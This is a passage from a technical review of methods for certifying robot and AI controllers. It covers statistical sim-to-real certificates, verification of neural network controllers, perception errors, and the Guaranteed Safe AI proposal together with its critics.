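The incumbent must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. The corridor robot always steers back by exactly a fifth of its offset, so its records contain no example of steering by a quarter, and reweighting the records can't supply one. Its engineers would have to add random steering and record the probability of each action. Even then, the method suits small changes better than a completely new way of driving, which would produce extreme weights. It also assumes that the runs are independent and that the machine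 doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as the main limitation. At 20 steps per second, the running task would take five and a half days of continuous operation.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, do not need records of the incumbent's actions on the new machine. They assume they can record an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only its states in the new one. The learned controller runs alongside several alternatives that also match the training records, and it stops as soon as one of them would act differently. With high probability, its cost before stopping is close to the expert's over the same period, however the dynamics change. This helps only if stopping is safe, which it would be for the corridor robot but not for a drone in flight.

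### Simulated trials with a correction

If engineers can run the candidate itself, they can measure its performance directly and use simulation to reduce the number of trials. The simplest statistical certificate uses only simulated runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a controller's average cost, its probability of failure and two measures of its worst runs, however complicated the simulator is. It also corrects the confidence level when engineers pick the best of several candidates, which matters for searches like the one by Akella and colleagues.

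The basic bounds assume that the simulator reproduces the real probabilities exactly. Vincent and colleagues extend them to simulators whose probabilities are wrong by up to a specified amount. For example, if no event's probability differs by more than 2 percentage points between simulator and reality, a failure rate of at most 1% in simulation implies a rate of at most 3% in reality. The engineers have to supply the 2-point limit, and the certificate may be false if the true difference is larger.

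Paired trials measure the correction instead. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the controller in a small number of real scenes, recreate each scene in simulation, and run many more scenes in simulation only. Their basic estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

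Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 40 further scenes that the engineers also set up in reality, it succeeds 31 times in simulation and 28 times on the hardware. The correction is −7.5 points, so the estimated success rate on hardware is 72.5%.

The simulator reduces the number of hardware trials needed only if it predicts individual outcomes well. In this example, the variance of a real outcome is about 0.21. If simulation and reality disagree in 10% of the pairs, the variance of their difference is about 0.09, and the correction is more precise than a direct estimate from the same trials. If they disagree in 40%, that variance is about 0.39, and the corrected estimate is worse than one from the real trials alone. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials for two controllers that handle objects. They also give an example in which the simulator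 was too inaccurate to help.

### Betting with simulators

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for pairs. Only real trials count as evidence, and the simulators just help to choose the stakes. For every possible value μ of the robot's true average score, the method keeps a separate capital and multiplies it after each trial by

1 + stake · (score − μ).

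If μ is the true average, the capital does not grow on average, whatever the stakes. The method rejects a value of μ once its capital reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval that engineers can inspect after every trial.

Good stakes rule out false values sooner. Suppose the simulators predict a 90% success rate and the value under test is 50%. The paper's stake formula, at full strength, gives a stake of 1.6, so a success multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. Six successes in a row raise the capital to 34 and rule out 50%. With half the stake, it would take nine successes in a row. If the simulators are wrong and the robot fails often, the capital shrinks and the interval stays wide but valid. The method uses a bank of simulators and gives more weight to those that have predicted the results well so far.

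Across synthetic data and robot tests, the intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those from other methods with valid coverage. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most ten. The robot tests covered a humanoid following speed commands, a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, and a mobile arm, for which Chen and Weng replayed recorded results.

Much of this gain did not require a simulator of the robot. For the four-legged robot and the arm, the "simulators" were generic probability distributions with a wide range of averages and spreads. For the humanoid, three physical simulations roughly matched much larger generic banks overall and narrowed the interval faster at the start. A deliberately biased bank still reduced the interval's width by 23% on average, but the reduction had a spread of 60 percentage points.

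### Comparing the routes

| Route | Data from the real machine | Risk during collection | What the guarantee covers | If the simulator is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error envelope and worst-case proof | One-step errors across the domain | Test inputs, but no runs of the candidate | Every run, if the envelope holds | Wide envelope and often no certificate |
| Robust Markov decision process | None, if engineers can justify the set | None | Average cost | False guarantee if reality is outside the set |
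| SPiDR | None in theory, tuning trials in practice | First runs of an untested controller | Average cost | False guarantee if the simulators share the error |
| Dejavu | Many runs of the incumbent | That of normal operation | Average cost of every controller deployed | More data and more rejected candidates |
| Simulated trials, assumed gap | None, if engineers can justify the gap | None | Averages, failure rates and measures of bad runs | False guarantee if the gap is larger than assumed |
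| Paired trials | Runs of the candidate, matched in simulation | Runs of an uncertified candidate | Average score | Little or no saving |
| Betting with simulators | Runs of the candidate | Runs of an uncertified candidate | Average score | Wider interval |

An average cost can hide runs with many violations. In the running benchmark, a controller that broke the speed limit at every step of one run in twenty, and never in the others, would meet the cost limit of 5. If designers instead count any run with a violation as one failure, the average becomes a failure rate. That rate is still averaged over the test conditions, so a robot that stays on one bad floor may fail every time even if the rate is low.

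Worst-case proofs have the clearest advantage over trials when failures must be extremely rare. By the formula for N samples, showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure. A proof can cover those runs before the candidate has moved, including runs where the floor pushes the same way at every step. However, an envelope measured by random sampling needs a similarly large number of samples, because it must cover the errors over a whole run with equally high probability. The proof therefore keeps its advantage only when a physical limit or a trustworthy Lipschitz bound supports the envelope, and when the resulting margin still lets the robot do its task.

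Statistical certificates do not depend on a bound on unmeasured errors, which was the assumption that failed in ForeReach's false certificate, where a wrong bound passed every check. A trial of the finished controller includes all the errors the machine makes under the test conditions, whether or not anyone has modelled them. It can also score outcomes that a reduced model cannot represent, such as a fall. The calculation is no harder for a neural network than for a simple steering rule. With paired trials or betting, even a very inaccurate simulator cannot invalidate the result. If a machine can be allowed to fail occasionally during testing and will work in conditions like those of the tests, a statistical certificate is usually the better-supported guarantee.

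Engineers can also combine the two approaches by using a worst-case certificate to establish the first safe incumbent. Any spare margin allows random steering, which makes the incumbent's data useful for testing other controllers. Engineers can then use Dejavu with these data to approve faster controllers that would fail the worst-case proof, though the guarantee after that covers only the average cost.

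## Learned controllers, cameras and AI systems beyond robotics

Statistical certificates apply unchanged to neural networks, but worst-case certificates are harder to extend to them. The software that computes the reachable tube has to bound every control input the controller might produce from any state in the current set, and a network with thousands of parameters has no short formula for this bound. If the controller uses camera images, the certificate must also cover every image the camera might capture.

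### Bounding a network over a set of states

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to steer the corridor robot:

u = −0.2 · ReLU(e) + 0.2 · ReLU(−e).

One unit acts when e is positive and the other when e is negative. Together they give u = −0.2e, the same steering as before, which keeps the robot within 0.2 m of the centre line.

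A program that bounds each unit separately gets a much worse result. If the offset lies within r of the centre, each unit's output lies between 0 and r, so the input lies between −0.2r and 0.2r. These bounds are correct, but they omit which input goes with which offset. The program must therefore allow for a robot on the right that steers further right, so the next set extends to 1.2r + 0.04. Starting from the centre line, this tube reaches the walls on the seventh step.

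Linear bounds preserve the connection. For offsets between −r and r, ReLU(e) lies between the lines e/2 and (e + r)/2. With these bounds for both units, the input lies within 0.1r of −0.2e. The next set extends to 0.9r + 0.04, and the tube settles at 0.4 m, which is twice the true value but does not reach the walls. If the program also splits the set at zero, each unit is linear on either side, and the result is exactly 0.2 m.

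The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds and splits in this way. Splitting every unit in a network with 100 ReLU units could produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so such verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose.

### One network for every model that fits the data

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, certify a network for a machine whose equations are only partly known. They assume that engineers can list every term that might appear in them:

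dx/dt = A · Z(x, u).

Z contains the listed terms, such as the sine of an angle or the motor torque, and A contains their unknown coefficients. Noisy measurements can't determine these coefficients exactly, so the controller must bring the machine to rest at a target for every set of coefficients consistent with the measurements.

The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Hu and colleagues train one network as the controller and another as V. Besides V being positive, they require

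2 · V′ · Â · Z + c · |V′ · Δ|² + |P · Z|²/c < 0

at every state except the target. V′ is the gradient of V and Â the estimated coefficients, so the first term is twice the rate at which V changes on the estimated model. The other two terms bound the most that errors in the coefficients could add. Δ limits the total measurement noise, P is a matrix computed from the test data that converts noise into coefficient errors, and c is a positive number chosen during training.

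The solver dReal then checks the condition over a whole region. It divides the region into boxes and computes an interval containing every value the left-hand side can take in each box. If the whole interval is negative, it discards the box. Otherwise, it halves the box and tries again. If a box becomes very small without passing, the training program adds states from it to the training data and resumes training. The interval check fails close to the target because both sides of the condition approach zero, so Hu and colleagues cut out a small ball there and analyse it with a linear approximation.

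A network that balances a pendulum upright was certified in simulation using 50 measurements. The analysis inside the ball uses the largest curvature found at sampled points as a bound, which is not rigorous. Adding data made certification harder, because the noise limit allows all the measurement errors to point the same way and so grows with the number of measurements. Certification still succeeded with 1,000 measurements. The proof does not cover a term missing from Z or a gust of wind during operation.

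### The perception gap

The controllers so far have read the true state, but a real controller reads sensors. If the corridor robot misjudges its offset by v, it steers by −0.2(e + v), and

e(next) = 0.8e − 0.2v + d.

The worst offset is now 0.2 m plus the largest possible v, or 0.25 m for a sensor accurate to 5 cm. The method can handle perception errors as long as engineers can bound them.

Errors between simulation and hardware are difficult to bound for a controller that reads camera images directly. The Euclidean distance between the pixel values of a rendered and a real image is a poor measure of whether they show the same objects. In a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a cloud that darkens every pixel by 0.1 changes the image by 0.1 × √128, or about 1.13. Erasing a black post that covers one pixel of a white floor changes it by only 1. An error bound large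 enough to allow for the cloud therefore also allows images in which the post has vanished, and a controller cannot be guaranteed to avoid an obstacle that may be missing from its images.

### A racing car in a hallway

Lidar measures distances with laser beams. Its geometry is simpler than a camera's, but it caused a similar problem in an early hardware study. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car from lidar readings alone. The car drove at constant throttle, at up to about 2.4 m/s. Their model combined simple equations of motion with the distance each ray should measure in a hallway of known shape.

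They set out to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to turn one corner, from any start in a band 20 cm wide. Their tool, Verisig, rewrites a network as a set of differential equations, so that software that computes reachable tubes can analyze the network and the car as one system. Ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays passed. The researchers had to cut the starting band into slices 2 to 5 mm wide, and the average time to verify a slice ranged from one to six and a half hours, depending on the network.

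The network accounted for about a tenth of that time. Calculations for the car and the lidar took most of it, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and each case must be calculated separately. With 41 rays, one network passed in 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped the other two after 24 hours. No network with 61 rays passed, and the full sensor has 1,081 rays.

These proofs covered the nominal model without an error envelope. The researchers then had each of the twelve networks drive ten times in a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the hallway unchanged.

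| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that passed verification | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two that did not | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, but the two unverified networks did just as well there as the verified ones. In the unchanged hallway, networks trained with the TD3 algorithm completed 50 of 60 runs safely, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with DDPG, an older algorithm.

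Reflections caused the crashes. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction, so a wall half a metre away can read as 5 m, the longest distance the model allows. More than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 cm of the prediction. If the envelope used the same error bound for every ray, a bound wide enough to cover the reflected rays would allow almost any reading.

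The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays near the corner. Four networks drove safely in 24% to 83% of runs. A set of faults like this describes the sensor better than a ball does, because it leaves the other rays accurate. But five of 21 rays can fail in 20,349 combinations at each time step, and the researchers could not use their existing algorithms to train a network that withstood the faults.

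### Reachable sets over generated images

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned image generator to model what a camera might see. The generator produces an image from the machine's state and a short list of random numbers, z, which represent conditions the state leaves out, such as lighting and road texture. At each time step, the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the controller's output over all permitted values of z, and the method computes the next set of states from those bounds.

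The guarantee assumes that for every state and every real environment, some z produces an image within ε of the camera's. If this holds and the calculation includes all images within ε of the generated ones, the tube contains the machine's real path. This envelope can be much better than one large ball around a single rendered image. Changing z can change the lighting without moving the post, so ε only has to cover the generator's errors.

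Ma and colleagues tested the assumption by searching for the best z for each image in a test set. The average error fell as they increased the dimension of z. But the theorem needs a bound on the error for every image, including images from conditions missing from the test set, such as the first snowfall or a cracked lens. The theorem also assumes the equations of motion are exact, so a full certificate would need a separate envelope for errors in those equations.

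The calculation covers the worst case over images but only a random sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues tried to verify 2,000 starting states and subtracted about 3 percentage points from the share that passed to get a bound with 95% confidence. Even if every state passed, this would guarantee a probability of about 97%, while the formula for N samples would give 99.85%.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft, car and drone, and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. For the real car, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt the generator from the simulated streets. Their training method gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier ones. They name low image resolution as a limitation: the drone's images were 64 × 64 pixels, and the other vehicles' images were only 8 × 16 greyscale pixels.

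### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certificates for AI systems in general, including those that give medical advice or write software. The scheme has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

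The world model replaces the nominal model and its error envelope. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to competing models, and Knightian uncertainty, which, like an error envelope, gives only a set of possibilities. The proof must hold for every possibility in that set. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty to model people, with a set of possible behaviours for each person.

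They also give a simple rule for the remaining error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with one-step coverage, this guarantee weakens over a long run even when ε is small, and engineers still have to determine ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes learned world models with measurable error a research goal. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the model during operation and switch to a backup system if observations contradicted it.

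The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. The programme's original aims included demonstrating AI with quantitative guarantees in physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this workflow because general models were acquiring the necessary skills faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of cyber-physical projects and now backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

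In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann (2026), writes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027, and controlling physical systems remains one of its later goals.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Software avoids much of that difficulty because a precisely defined programming language fixes what each instruction does. The model error is therefore close to zero, as long as the compiler and hardware work as specified. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

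### People, markets and open environments

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model outside such controlled settings. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get data about the starting conditions accurate enough for strong proofs. People are even harder to model, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set certain to contain every way a person might react. Another critic, in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how a system that had to be cautious about a million possible models could ever do anything.

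Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker because a planner needs to predict only one course of events and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a certificate must bound every course of events that might occur.

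For many physical tasks, a conservative model is enough. Suppose a robot shares its corridor with people who never move faster than 2 m/s. The robot drives at 0.5 m/s and can brake steadily to a stop in half a second, travelling 12.5 cm as it does. A person covers at most 1 m in that time. If the robot starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.13 m, it will stop before they touch, wherever the person walks. The certificate does not rule out a person walking into the stationary robot. The limit on walking speed bounds people's movements, which data alone could not have done.

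Nobody knows a comparable limit for a chatbot that gives advice. The things a reader might do after reading a sentence include harmful acts, so a certificate covering all of them would rule out every reply. Justifying a smaller set would require a bound on how strongly words can influence people. Some useful guarantees are possible in markets. For example, someone who buys shares without borrowing cannot lose more than the purchase price, even if the share price falls to zero. But guaranteeing a profit would require a bound on how other traders behave, including how they react to the system's own trades.

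Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrow tasks that need no elaborate world model, such as making a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The difficulty depends on the specification. Engineers can prove that the machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list, because that is a statement about software, but proving that no permitted sequence could cause harm would require a model of biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared the biological knowledge needed for one such proposal to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those building generally capable AI.
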